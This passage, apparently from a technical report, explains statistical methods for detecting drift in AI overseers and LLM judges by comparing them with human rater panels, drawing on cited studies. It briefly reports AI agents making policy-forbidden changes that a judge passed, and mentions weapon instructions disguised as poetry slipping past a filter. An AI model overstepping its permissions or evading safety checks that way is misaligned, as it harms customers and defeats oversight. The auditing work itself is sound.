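Both sums run over all the items. $F$ is the share of the disagreement between the two periods that disagreement within them does not explain. If the true shares on every item went from 70/30 to 50/50, two people from different periods would differ 50% of the time, while two people from the same period would differ 46% of the time on average, so $F$ would be 0.04/0.50, or 8%.

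Summing before dividing matters because the ratio for a single item can be extreme, and an item with no dissent in either period gives zero divided by zero. According to Mary-Huard and Balding, the gain in precision outweighs a small bias.

No such exact correction exists for Jensen–Shannon divergence, but DeDeo and colleagues offer an approximate one. The auditor repeatedly draws artificial votes from the observed shares, measures how far the average divergence rises above the original, and subtracts that rise from the original. DeDeo and colleagues recommend the method when the number of votes is at least the number of possible answers. It still fails on unanimous items, because redrawing from a 3–0 vote always gives 3–0, so the estimated bias is zero.

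### Testing for drift by shuffling votes

A permutation test shows whether a distance is larger than chance would produce, and it works with any of these measures.

1. The auditor calculates the average distance between old and new votes over all the items.
2. For each item, the auditor pools the old and new votes, shuffles them, and deals them back into two groups of the original sizes.
3. The auditor recalculates the average distance.
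4. After several thousand repetitions, the auditor counts how often the shuffled votes gave a distance at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.

Suppose all ten old raters approved an answer and only six of ten new ones do. Shuffling the votes between the two groups puts all four "unacceptable" votes in the same group 8.7% of the time, so even this change could be due to chance. If a second item shows the same pattern, the combined p-value is 0.75%. Shuffling within each item preserves its overall level of disagreement, and the upward bias doesn't distort the comparison because the shuffled distances have it too.

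The test assumes that votes are independent, so one strict new rater who judged hundreds of items could look like overwhelming evidence of drift. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *GRASP*, where they compared demographic groups of raters, by keeping each rater's votes together and shuffling the group labels among the raters. An auditor can do the same by shuffling raters, each with all their votes, between the old and new panels, provided that both panels judged the same items.

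Shuffling whole raters requires more raters. There are only 20 ways to divide six raters into two panels of three, and swapping the panels leaves the distance unchanged, so the p-value can't fall below 10% however many items they judge. With five raters in each panel, it can fall to 0.8%. This is a reason to use a larger panel even when a few votes per item would estimate the overall disagreement rate well enough.

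Panels also need similar members from one audit to the next. GRASP includes a ratio of agreement within a group to agreement with everyone else, roughly the reverse of normalised cross-kappa. A ratio above 1 means that members of the group agree with one another more than with other raters. On DICES, the chatbot safety data, it was 1.26 for White men and 0.54 for Asian women. The White men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", so if their share of a panel doubled between audits, the votes could shift with no change in anyone's standards. Only some of these group differences remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of groups tested. An auditor who tests 20 topics separately needs the same kind of correction, because on average one in 20 will fall below a 5% threshold by chance.

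### What an average over items can hide

An average distance can't distinguish a tiny change everywhere from a huge change in a few places. Suppose approval falls from 95% to 5% on ten items in 1,000, which might all concern the same dangerous request. The average total variation is 0.009, the same as if approval had fallen by 0.9 percentage points on every item.

Squaring the differences helps, since the reversals then count 100 times as much as the small general change. The auditor should still list the items with the largest changes and collect more votes on them. Some of those changes will be flukes, because an item is more likely to top the list if sampling error exaggerated its change.

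Pooling votes before measuring the distance can hide even more. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) propose a version of Jensen–Shannon divergence for baselines with too few votes per item. It groups the items by their median or most common human answer, pools all the votes in each group, and compares the pooled distributions. Suppose people split 80/20 in favour of "acceptable" on every item in a group. An overseer that always approves the same 80% of the items and always rejects the other 20% has the same pooled distribution, so its divergence is zero, even though it contradicts 80% of the raters on every item it rejects.

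Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement. In their data, the pooled divergence between Mistral Large 2 and the experts who scored SummEval for coherence was 0.36 overall, 0.69 on the summaries that all three experts scored identically, and 0.30 on those with the least agreement. The model never gave the lowest score and hardly ever gave the highest, while the experts' median was the highest score for over 24% of the summaries. An auditor with only the overall figure would miss that the judge did worst where the experts agreed most. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of judges for software engineering, also recommends reporting results at each level of human agreement.

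### Why an overseer's votes don't spread out like a panel's

All these methods can compare a panel with repeated runs of an overseer, but the results must be interpreted differently. Elangovan and colleagues ran Claude 3 Sonnet 20 times per item on MNLI, one of the datasets behind ChaosNLI, at a high temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random. On the items that divided people most, human raters had an alpha of 0.04. The model's runs had an alpha of 0.93 on those items, nearly as high as the 0.97 they had on items where the human raters were unanimous.

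*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) found the same thing in a more recent experiment, where every run gave an identical answer in some conditions. The paper's explanation is that temperature can only spread out probability that the model already gives to other answers. Differences between runs are noise around one judgment, while people differ partly because they interpret the item differently. Judges were less consistent in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), repeating their own verdicts 86% of the time at the same temperature.

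A consistent overseer can be sensible and still be far from the panel. If it always gives the majority answer on a 70/30 item, its total variation distance from the panel is 0.30. With ten human votes and 40 runs of the overseer, the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.6%. This shows only that the overseer doesn't behave like ten people, which the auditor already knew, so it isn't evidence of drift.

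The table shows the total variation for each of the three imaginary overseers from the earlier 1,000-item example, assuming that the auditor knows the true human shares and runs each overseer many times.

| Overseer | Expected mismatches with majority labels | Average total variation from the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Votes like a random rater | 145 | 0 |
| Always gives the majority answer | 50 | 0.145 |
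| Follows the majority except on 95 clear items | 145 | 0.23 |

Total variation separates the two overseers that had the same number of mismatches, but it gives a perfect score to the one that chooses verdicts at random in proportion to the panel's votes. As a content filter, that overseer would sometimes approve and sometimes reject the same borderline answer, which few companies would want. If an overseer always gives the same verdict on an item, total variation is the share of raters who gave a different one, so repeated runs add nothing to a comparison of that verdict with the individual votes.

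The spread also depends on settings that have little to do with judgment, such as temperature. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the standard deviation of a judge's repeated scores rose from 0.07 to 1.01 as the temperature went from 0 to 1, while its ranking of the answers hardly changed. Inoshita and colleagues tested four models, and all of them moved closer to the human distributions at higher temperatures. For Qwen3-8B, the divergence fell from 0.55 to 0.45. If someone raised the temperature between two audits of one of these models, the second audit would record an improvement even though the model had not changed.

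Using several models doesn't solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the verdicts of nine models with the 100 human votes on ChaosNLI items. The average total variation distance between the two distributions was 0.19 on the third of the items that divided people least and 0.35 on the third that divided them most. Part of that increase is sampling error, since even nine human votes would differ from the true shares by about 0.19 on an item that splits 40/35/25. The rest fits the paper's explanation that the models tend to make the same mistakes and settle on the same answer.

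The auditor could instead ask the overseer to predict what share of people would choose each answer. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) argues that a judge standing in for a group of experts should predict a distribution. It separates two reasons the prediction may be uncertain, which are that the experts disagree or that the judge does not know what they think. In a test with dice whose bias the researchers knew, the judge's stated confidence did not indicate how large its error was. An auditor should therefore check predicted shares against real votes before relying on them.

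Matching the distribution can also conflict with matching the majority. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, trained a classifier that came closer to the human distributions on GoEmotions than its rivals did, with a divergence of 0.49 against 0.53 for the best alternative trained on the same vote shares. But its confidence in the majority answer was less accurate, with a calibration error of 0.19 against 0.11. An update to an overseer could likewise improve one measure and worsen the other, so the auditor should choose between them before seeing the results, based on whether the overseer's job is to give a verdict or to represent a range of opinion.

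For an overseer that gives verdicts, the auditor can measure its distance from the panel at baseline and again later, using the same settings, items and human votes. Suppose an overseer that always gave the majority answer began to contradict the panel on 60 of the items where the raters split 95/5. Its average total variation would rise from 0.145 to 0.199. Only the increase of 0.054 is drift, since the original 0.145 comes from the overseer giving the same answer every time on items where the raters disagree.

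## Does the overseer differ from earlier raters more than they differ from one another?

A distribution distance penalises an overseer for always giving the same verdict on an item that divides people. But each human rater also gives only one verdict per item, so an auditor can treat the overseer as one more rater and check whether it agrees with the human raters about as much as they agree with one another.

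### Leaving out one rater at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a statistical test. They designed it for researchers who want to replace human raters with a language model, and they recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

1. The researcher leaves out one rater.
2. For each item, the researcher calculates what share of the remaining raters gave the same answer as the left-out rater, and what share gave the same answer as the model.
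3. The researcher counts the items on which the model did at least as well as the left-out rater, and those on which the rater did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the rater's lead over the model is smaller than an allowance, $\varepsilon$. The allowance reflects the money and effort that a model saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
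5. The researcher repeats this for every rater and corrects for the number of tests.
6. The model passes if it beats at least half the raters, meaning that their lead over it is reliably smaller than the allowance.

Suppose a model and a rater give the same verdict on 80 of 100 items. On the other 20, the rater is closer to the remaining raters 12 times and the model is closer eight times, so the rater leads by four percentage points across all 100 items. The model counts as beating the rater with an allowance of 0.2 (p = 0.0003) but not with an allowance of 0.1 (p = 0.09).

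Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two of the models couldn't process images, so only four took part in the image tasks. These are the results without any worked examples in the prompt:

| Dataset | Task | Raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | Name the relation between two words | 8 crowdworkers | 2 of 6 |
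| LGBTeen | Assess emotional support given to queer teenagers | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Compare two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | Answer questions about climate articles | 4 trained raters | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Judge sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowdworkers | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval | Score summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| 10k Prompts | Score the quality of prompts | 13 trained raters | 2 of 6 |
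| CEBaB-S | Guess a review's star rating | 10 crowdworkers | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion | Score features of skin lesions in images | 6 trained raters | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Describe abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 1 of 4 |

When the prompt included four worked examples, two models also passed on SummEval, leaving MT-Bench as the only dataset where no model passed. Results also varied within datasets. On skin lesions, every model passed for features involving colour, but the models did poorly on features involving shape.

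An auditor who borrows this test to look for drift should change the allowance. Saving money can justify accepting a slightly worse rater, but it is irrelevant to whether an overseer has changed. With an allowance of 0.2 and enough items, an overseer could go from leading the experts by 5 points to trailing them by 12 and pass both times.

The number of items also has to stay the same across audits. With fewer items, the t-test is less likely to show that the rater's lead is below the allowance, so an unchanged overseer could pass on 200 items and fail on 50. For comparing models, Calderon and colleagues recommend the average share of items on which the model does at least as well as the left-out rater. More items make that average more precise without pushing it up or down.

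The test also favors models that agree with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets a perfect average if it always gives the panel's majority answer. On SummEval, the experts gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B's scores had a correlation of 0.12 with people's across the dataset, but it passed on consistency because it gave the top score about as often as the experts did.

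### When raters judge different items

Large panels rarely have every rater judge every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human verdicts on each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three verdicts with the model's and calculates alpha again. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, the replacement lowers alpha by less than a margin of

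$$0.1 \times (1 - \alpha_{\text{human}}).$$

The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), or in 95 (47%) when each model used its best prompt. CIFAR-10H has an original label for every photograph, so it could be used to check whether the raters that pass the test are good ones. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

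That result is encouraging, but people hardly disagree about these photographs. Rating chatbot safety, as in the DICES dataset, is closer to an overseer's work. The DICES raters' alpha was only 0.20, and replacing one of them with a model lowered it for 10 of the 11 models.

### Measuring the gap in standard deviations

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 language-model judges with human raters on 1,994 answers to factual questions. Three experts and each judge scored every answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. The average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.801.

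After removing judges whose scores correlated with the human average at less than 0.80, the researchers calculated

$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}},$$

where $\kappa_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's average kappa with the three raters, and $\mu_{\text{human}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between people. They called 23 judges "human-like" because their z-scores were between −1 and 1. Four more scored above 1, and the researchers called these "super-consistent". They accept that such a judge could be either more reliable than people or too simple.

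The standard deviation is the weak part of this method, because three raters form only three pairs. If the pairs had kappas of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, a judge with a kappa of 0.77 would have a z-score of −1.8. If they had kappas of 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, the same judge would have a z-score of −0.7 and count as human-like, although the average human kappa is 0.80 in both cases.

The published z-scores are also hard to reconcile with the human kappa of 0.801. A judge with that kappa should have a z-score of zero, but in the results a z-score of zero corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78. Han and colleagues explain that the human average changes depending on which judge is in the group. If a z-score of zero corresponded to 0.801 and the standard deviations stayed the same, only about half of the 27 successful judges would still qualify.

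### Netflix's weekly band

Netflix has used a similar comparison in its weekly check on the judge that evaluates its recommendation explanations. According to Kong and colleagues, each sample has about 300 explanations, with fixed proportions that passed without revision, passed after revision or never passed. The sample favours newer titles, where the company expects drift to appear first.

Netflix scores the judge and each individual rater against the raters' majority verdict on three measures:

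- Specificity is the share of bad explanations that the judge or rater correctly fails.
- Recall is the share of good explanations that they correctly pass.
- Reasoning agreement is the share of bad explanations that they fail for the same reason as people did.

For each measure, the judge's score must satisfy

$$\text{judge} \ge \text{mean of raters} - 2 \times \text{standard deviation of raters}.$$

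Suppose three raters have specificities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. Their mean is 0.85 and their standard deviation is 0.05, so the judge must score at least 0.75. A score below the threshold for any measure raises an alert. Software then rewrites the judge's instructions using the accumulated human labels, and a person reviews the new version before it goes live. Netflix keeps the old version as a backup.

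During a five-week test with tens of millions of members, the judge stayed within the band every week on every measure, both overall and for new titles alone. The alarm therefore never went off, and Netflix has tested the automatic re-tuning only offline. The test is also weak evidence that the band would detect drift, since nobody knows whether any occurred.

The people reading the samples found problems that the scores did not reflect. Some explanations compared stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every criterion but were confusing.

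### Do raters have an unfair advantage?

Netflix scores each rater against a majority that includes that rater's own vote. With three raters, a rater can disagree with the majority only if both others disagree with that rater. The judge has no vote in that majority, so it lacks this advantage.

We can calculate the effect for the earlier baseline of 1,000 items, where raters split 95/5 on 700 items, 70/30 on 200 and 50/50 on 100. Suppose three raters drawn from this pool choose the majority labels.

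| Who is compared with the majority of three | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| One of the three raters | 90% |
| A fourth rater from the same pool | 83% |
| An overseer that always gives the pool's most common answer | 90% |

So the method inflates the human raters' scores by about seven points in this example, and even the best possible overseer can only match them. If the raters differed only by chance, two standard deviations on 300 such items would be about four points, so an overseer that judged exactly like a fourth person would usually fall below the band. Lasting differences in strictness between real raters would widen the band.

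This bias makes Netflix's check stricter on the judge, so the judge's clean record is somewhat more impressive than it looks. But it also means an alert could come from the scoring method. The raters' advantage shrinks as panels grow, from 18 points with three raters to 11 with five on a 70/30 item. Calderon and colleagues avoid it by comparing both the rater and the model with only the remaining raters.

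### Steady judges can still be wrong

Part of the disagreement among people comes from individual raters changing their minds, as they did on about a quarter of the difficult items they judged twice. Some AI judges are much more consistent. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), a judge based on GPT-4.1 mini assessed 2,160 simulated conversations between customers and AI agents that worked for an airline or a shop. It passed or failed each conversation twice, and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded 435 exam papers four times on 28 criteria, and pairs of runs agreed on 98.4% of the decisions on average.

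Numerical ratings can be far less stable. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked 12 judges to rate answers on scales of one to five and one to ten. Each judge rated every answer ten times. The steadiest judges gave their own most common score 70% to 80% of the time, and some others did so only 40% to 50% of the time. These judges had more options than pass or fail and ran at a higher temperature than Im's judge (0.7 against 0.4), so the difference in stability doesn't show that newer judges are steadier.

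High consistency makes change easy to detect. A judge that repeats 98.2% of its verdicts should change about 18 in 1,000 when rerun without an update. If it changed 60 after an update, the auditor could be almost certain, without collecting new human votes, that the update had affected it. But the auditor would still not know whether the new verdicts were better.

A consistent judge can still be a poor one, as Im's judge shows. It agreed on only 56.2% of the conversations with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks whether the customer database ended up in the correct state. In 11 conversations that two human raters examined, the agent had made a change that company policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed all 11, while a simple rule that checked for improper database changes caught them all.

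### When disagreement hides drift

The main objection to all these methods is that they give the overseer more freedom where people disagree more. Kong and colleagues defend this, arguing that it would be unfair to penalise a judge for finding an item hard when people do too. But an overseer could then drift on hard items without leaving the human range.

The margin in Omar and colleagues' test shows how much freedom this can be. A panel of three has three pairs of raters. Replacing one person with a model leaves one human pair and creates two pairs that include the model, so the new alpha is roughly $(\alpha_{\text{human}} + 2\alpha_{\text{model}})/3$, where $\alpha_{\text{model}}$ is the model's agreement with individual people. Given enough items, the model passes if

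$$\alpha_{\text{model}} > \alpha_{\text{human}} - 0.15\,(1 - \alpha_{\text{human}}).$$

| Agreement among people | Agreement the model needs |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.885 |
| 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | −0.035 |

In simulations, Omar and colleagues found that a model answering at random can pass the test when people barely agree (human alpha below 0.1), and they recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Even at 0.2, a model's agreement with people could fall from 0.20 to 0.09 and still be acceptable.

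In Im's data, the two human raters agreed on whether the agents had followed company policy in 65% of 120 conversations. After they clarified the criterion and judged again, they agreed on 74%. The AI judge matched their final labels about 67% of the time, which seems close to the human range, but calling every conversation compliant would have matched about 69%. (The last two figures are weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations, so the comparison with the raters is approximate.) An auditor should therefore check whether an overseer does better than giving the same answer every time before deciding that it judges like a person.

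### A task on which experts barely agree

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) encountered the problem in *TASTE* when they tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals in sets of three, with four researchers per set. They first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% when the researcher whose preference served as the label was strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only strongly confident preferences in which the two scores differed by at least two points out of five, and limited how often each proposal could appear. On the resulting 92 pairs, they estimated human agreement at 77%.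 For this estimate, they compared each label only with the preferences of researchers who had not taken part in the discussion that produced it.

The best model tested in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. That is clearly below the human level of 77%. It is above the original human figure of 53%, but that figure includes many pairs that the final test leaves out. An auditor must therefore measure the human range on the same items that the overseer judges.

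Even then, the range is uncertain. The 77% comes from pairs in which different researchers may have scored the two proposals. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. With so few pairs, the model's result could also be off by about ten points either way.

### How to make the range stricter

One solution is to calculate the band's width from past data and keep it fixed. If three raters' scores are roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation calculated from one week of scores will usually be between 0.16 and 1.9 times its true value. Combining 20 weeks narrows that range to about 0.8 to 1.2 times. A fixed band also wouldn't widen if the raters became careless. But a harder sample could lower everyone's scores and trigger a false alarm, so the auditor should either reuse the same items or set separate bands for easy and hard ones.

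The auditor should also record the direction of each mismatch. Suppose an overseer rejects 100 answers on which people are evenly divided, and after an update it approves all of them. It disagrees with a randomly chosen rater on about 50 both times, so a test that measures only the amount of agreement finds no drift. Counting the two kinds of mismatch separately shows that the overseer has gone from too strict to too lenient by the standards of half the raters. Netflix does something similar by measuring specificity and recall separately. In Im's study, the judge passed conversations that people had failed far more often than it failed conversations that people had passed. On whether the agent had handled the task correctly, the first kind of mismatch occurred in 39.9% of all conversations and the second in 1.8%.

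Finally, the auditor can test different kinds of item separately, as Netflix does with new titles. In TASTE, Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If the overall 60% comes from the same runs, it got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The researchers had told the human raters not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but found that the models gave this too much weight. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

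Eighteen pairs are too few to estimate accuracy precisely, and an auditor who divides 300 items into ten groups will have only about 30 in each. It is best to choose a few groups in advance, based on where a mistake would do the most harm, and collect enough items in each. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often enough for their test.

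## Should items that were contested at first labelling be left out?

The third remedy is to drop the items that divided the earlier raters and audit the overseer on the rest. The main justification is that a mismatch between the overseer's verdict and the majority label is stronger evidence of a change in the overseer when raters mostly agreed. Suppose an overseer has been judging items as a typical rater would, and an update may have reversed its leaning on one of them. If raters split 95/5 on that item, an unchanged overseer would contradict the majority label 5% of the time and a reversed one 95% of the time, so a mismatch multiplies the odds of a reversal by 19. A mismatch multiplies the odds by only 2.3 on a 70/30 item and leaves them unchanged on a 50/50 item.

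### Early arguments about easy and hard items

In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) proposed that computational linguists test algorithms only on the items that all raters had labelled the same way. The usual practice when building a test set was to calculate kappa for the whole dataset, then keep everything if kappa was above about 0.67 and discard everything if it was lower.

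The model has two kinds of item. Raters always agree on easy items, but on hard ones each rater independently picks one of two labels at random, so some hard items end up with matching labels by chance. If two raters agree on 900 of 1,000 items and both labels are equally likely on hard items, the 100 disagreements imply that about 100 of the agreements are also due to chance. With 95% confidence, up to 13.8% of the agreed items could be hard, even though kappa is 0.8. A third rater would cut that limit to 7.7%. With five raters who all agreed on 660 items, the limit would be 5%, although kappa could be as low as 0.52. A dataset with poor overall agreement can therefore contain a reliable subset.

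Beigman Klebanov and Beigman thought hard items were still useful for improving a theory, and could return to the test set once the theory settled them. For an overseer, the written policy is the equivalent of the theory. If a company's rules don't cover satire, raters may split on a satirical answer until someone writes a rule.

A year earlier, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) had made an argument about patterns in disagreement rather than about leaving items out. They simulated raters who made errors, then trained and tested a classifier on the resulting labels. When the errors were random, the classifier was better than its score suggested, because some of the test labels were wrong. When the raters overused one label, the classifier learned to overuse it too, and its score could be too high. This could happen even with a kappa above 0.8 if the input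 features were only weakly related to the true labels.

Excluding contested items does not correct for bad habits that the raters share. If all the raters approve dangerous answers when they are politely worded, those items look clear and stay in the audit, and an overseer with the same habit will match the raters' labels. Exclusion can also remove good items. If one rater said "unacceptable" in 28 of 30 disagreements with another, the first rater is probably stricter, and the 30 items may not be unusually hard.

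### What a unanimity filter lets through

The earlier baseline of 1,000 items (700 at 95/5, 200 at 70/30 and 100 at 50/50) can be used to test the filter. The filter works from recorded votes, and the chance that $n$ raters all agree on an item with two possible answers is

$$p^n + (1-p)^n.$$

Three raters have an 86% chance of all agreeing on a 95/5 item, 37% on a 70/30 item and 25% on a 50/50 item. Keeping only the unanimous items leaves about 600 clear items, 74 moderately divided ones and 25 evenly divided ones.

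| Raters per item | Unanimous items | Share of these that are truly divided | Clear items lost | Fresh human verdicts that differ from the stored label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 21% | 67 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 699 | 14% | 100 | 9.6% |
| 5 | 582 | 7% | 158 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 425 | 1% | 281 | 5.4% |

The last column shows regression to the mean. The auditor kept these items because their recorded votes happened to agree, but the next vote on each item depends on its true split among raters. Three raters agreed on each of the 699 items, yet a fourth from the same pool would contradict the stored label on about 67 of them. An auditor who expected almost no mismatches would mistake these mismatches for drift.

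The coin-flip model would also estimate that 14% of the 699 items are hard, but only because two errors happen to cancel when there are three raters. It counts every careless vote on a clear item as a coin flip, which makes the estimate too high, and it underestimates how often a 70/30 item looks unanimous, which makes the estimate too low.

Requiring unanimity among more raters removes most of the divided items, but it also loses many clear ones, because one rater's mistake is enough to exclude an item. Allowing one dissenter among ten raters would work better here. It would keep 672 items, of which 5% would be truly divided, and lose only 60 clear ones.

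Regression to the mean also appears in real data. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, six raters scored how well commit messages (programmers' notes on code changes) explained what had changed and why. On items where all six gave the same score, agreement was perfect by definition. When the researchers instead selected items on which five raters were unanimous and compared their scores with the sixth rater's, agreement (alpha) was 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why".

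An auditor can avoid the problem by using some votes to choose the items and others to estimate human disagreement. The auditor can also compare the overseer with its own earlier run on the same items, as long as the earlier verdicts weren't used to choose those items. If the auditor kept only items on which the overseer had matched the raters, the overseer's mismatches would start at zero and could only rise.

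### What exclusion gains and what it misses

Suppose the baseline holds one verdict per item, the overseer votes like a randomly chosen rater, and the auditor somehow knows which 700 of the 1,000 items are clear. After an update, the overseer's verdicts on the clear items go from a 95/5 split to 92/8, which adds about 19 mismatches with the baseline. That increase is 1.6 standard deviations of the usual random variation across all 1,000 items, but 2.4 among the clear items alone.

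Suppose instead that the overseer shifts from 70/30 to 40/60 on the moderately divided items. Its majority verdict reverses on 200 items, and an audit that dropped them can't detect the change.

The table shows the approximate chance of detecting each change if the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The three separate tests each need a stricter threshold to keep the overall risk at 5%.

| Method | Change on the clear items | Change on the 70/30 items |
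|---|---|---|
| Count all 1,000 items together | 50% | 67% |
| Keep only the clear items | 76% | 5% |
| Test the three groups separately | 61% | 90% |

Leaving out contested items works best for detecting the change it was designed to detect, but it would flag the other change no more often than it raises false alarms when nothing has changed. Separate tests detect both changes more often than one combined count does.

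A real filter helps less because it can't sort the items perfectly. When three raters choose the labels, the change on the clear items produces a shift of 2.1 standard deviations across the whole baseline and 2.5 on the unanimous items. Perfect sorting would have raised it to 3.6. Imperfect sorting also makes the result harder to interpret. The 699 unanimous items still include 74 of the 70/30 items, so the change on 70/30 items adds about 19 mismatches, while the change on clear items adds about 18. An auditor who assumed that every remaining item was clear would mistake the first change for the second.

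Leaving out contested items helps most when the verdicts being compared are noisy, as they are when new people judge old items. Many AI overseers are much more consistent. If an overseer repeats 98% of its verdicts when nothing has changed, contested items add little noise to a comparison between its old and new runs, so there is less reason to leave them out.

### Would a change in values appear first on contested items?

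An overseer may have to weigh several considerations, such as how useful an answer is and how much harm it could do. A small change in their relative weight would reverse its verdicts only on items where these considerations were nearly balanced. If those are also the items people disagree about, a change in the overseer's priorities would show up first in its verdicts on contested items.

In *JudgeProfile* (2026), people compared pairs of answers on individual attributes and overall. Two raters agreed in 92% of 1,087 attribute comparisons, but in only 62% of 396 overall comparisons. They may have seen much the same strengths and weaknesses but weighted them differently.

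Language models also tend to disagree on the same texts that people disagree on. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that models labelled alike, and 60% of the time on texts that models labelled differently. If successive versions of an overseer differ in the way that separate models do, many of their differences will be on contested items.

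Changes in an overseer's values may appear first on contested items, but this is still a conjecture. These studies compared people or models with one another, not an overseer before and after an update, and no study has been found that follows an overseer through several updates and records which verdicts change first. Other kinds of drift would probably appear on clear items. For example, if an overseer stopped recognising instructions for making a weapon when they were written as a poem, its verdicts would immediately contradict those of a unanimous panel.

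There is better evidence that exclusion can change what a baseline covers. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman suspected that hard items form clusters, in which case a filter could remove most of a topic. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), three language models labelled whether companies had complied with financial reporting standards. Only 4.4% of all items had the label "complied", but it was 2.3 times as common among items on which the models disagreed. Dropping those items would have left even fewer examples of this rare label.

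### Reporting clear and contested items separately

Reporting contested items separately, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend, can change how good a judge looks. On MNLI, a sentence-inference dataset, they used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between Claude 3 Sonnet's most common answer and the majority label from five raters.

| Raters who chose the majority label | Share of items | Agreement among raters | Agreement between model and majority |
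|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Five of five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model disagreed with all five raters on 11% of the unanimous items, and on 20% of those in SNLI, a similar dataset. Judged by the first row alone, though, it would seem to agree with people as well as they agree with one another. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels create much of the impression that models approximate the human majority. In their simulations, even random answers could appear to beat human agreement when most items were contested.

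But the comparison is unfair for both the unanimous and the most contested items. Raters' agreement is 1.00 on the unanimous items only because the researchers chose items on which the raters agreed, and it is low on the most contested items because the researchers chose items on which the raters disagreed. They did not use the model's answers to choose either group.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* directly tests this effect. On the summaries of computer code that divided raters most, GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat the human raters by 0.43 in alpha for both Java and Python. The researchers then put a human rater in the model's place and used the other two raters to decide which summaries were contested. The human appeared to beat those two by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On the same summaries, GPT-4-turbo's lead was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30. A judge's apparent superiority on contested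 items may therefore come entirely from how the items were selected.

Newer AI judges still trail human raters on clear items. The study also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that combine several AI agents' ratings. When all three human raters gave a summary the same score for how well it covered the code, the judges' agreement with that score was only 0.52 to 0.68. Selecting items on which the raters agreed exaggerates the human lead, but an auditor would most want a judge to match people on these items.

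An auditor who reports groups separately should also give the number of mismatches in each, because alpha can drop sharply when nearly all the items in a group have the same score. This partly explains why the five newer judges had alphas between −0.33 and 0.30 on the commit messages whose "why" score was unanimous.

### Weighting items instead of dropping them

Auditors who need a single score can give contested items less weight. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* proposes a measure called Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA) for ranking judges. For each item, $C_i$ is the average distance between two human ratings, $D_i$ is the average distance between the judge's rating and a human one, and $R_i$ is the distance expected from a judge that ignores the item and picks scores as often as people use them overall. The item's weight is

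$$w_i = \max(0,\; R_i - C_i),$$

and the score is

$$HCA = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - D_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - C_i)}.$$

A judge that picks at random scores about 0, and one that agrees with people as well as they agree with one another scores 1. Items on which people agree no better than chance have no weight.

HCA keeps more information than a unanimity rule. All six raters agreed on the "what" score for only 8.5% of the commit messages, and using just those made the confidence intervals 1.3 to 2 times as wide. HCA also uses messages on which the raters' scores differed by one point, and these had 46% of the weight.

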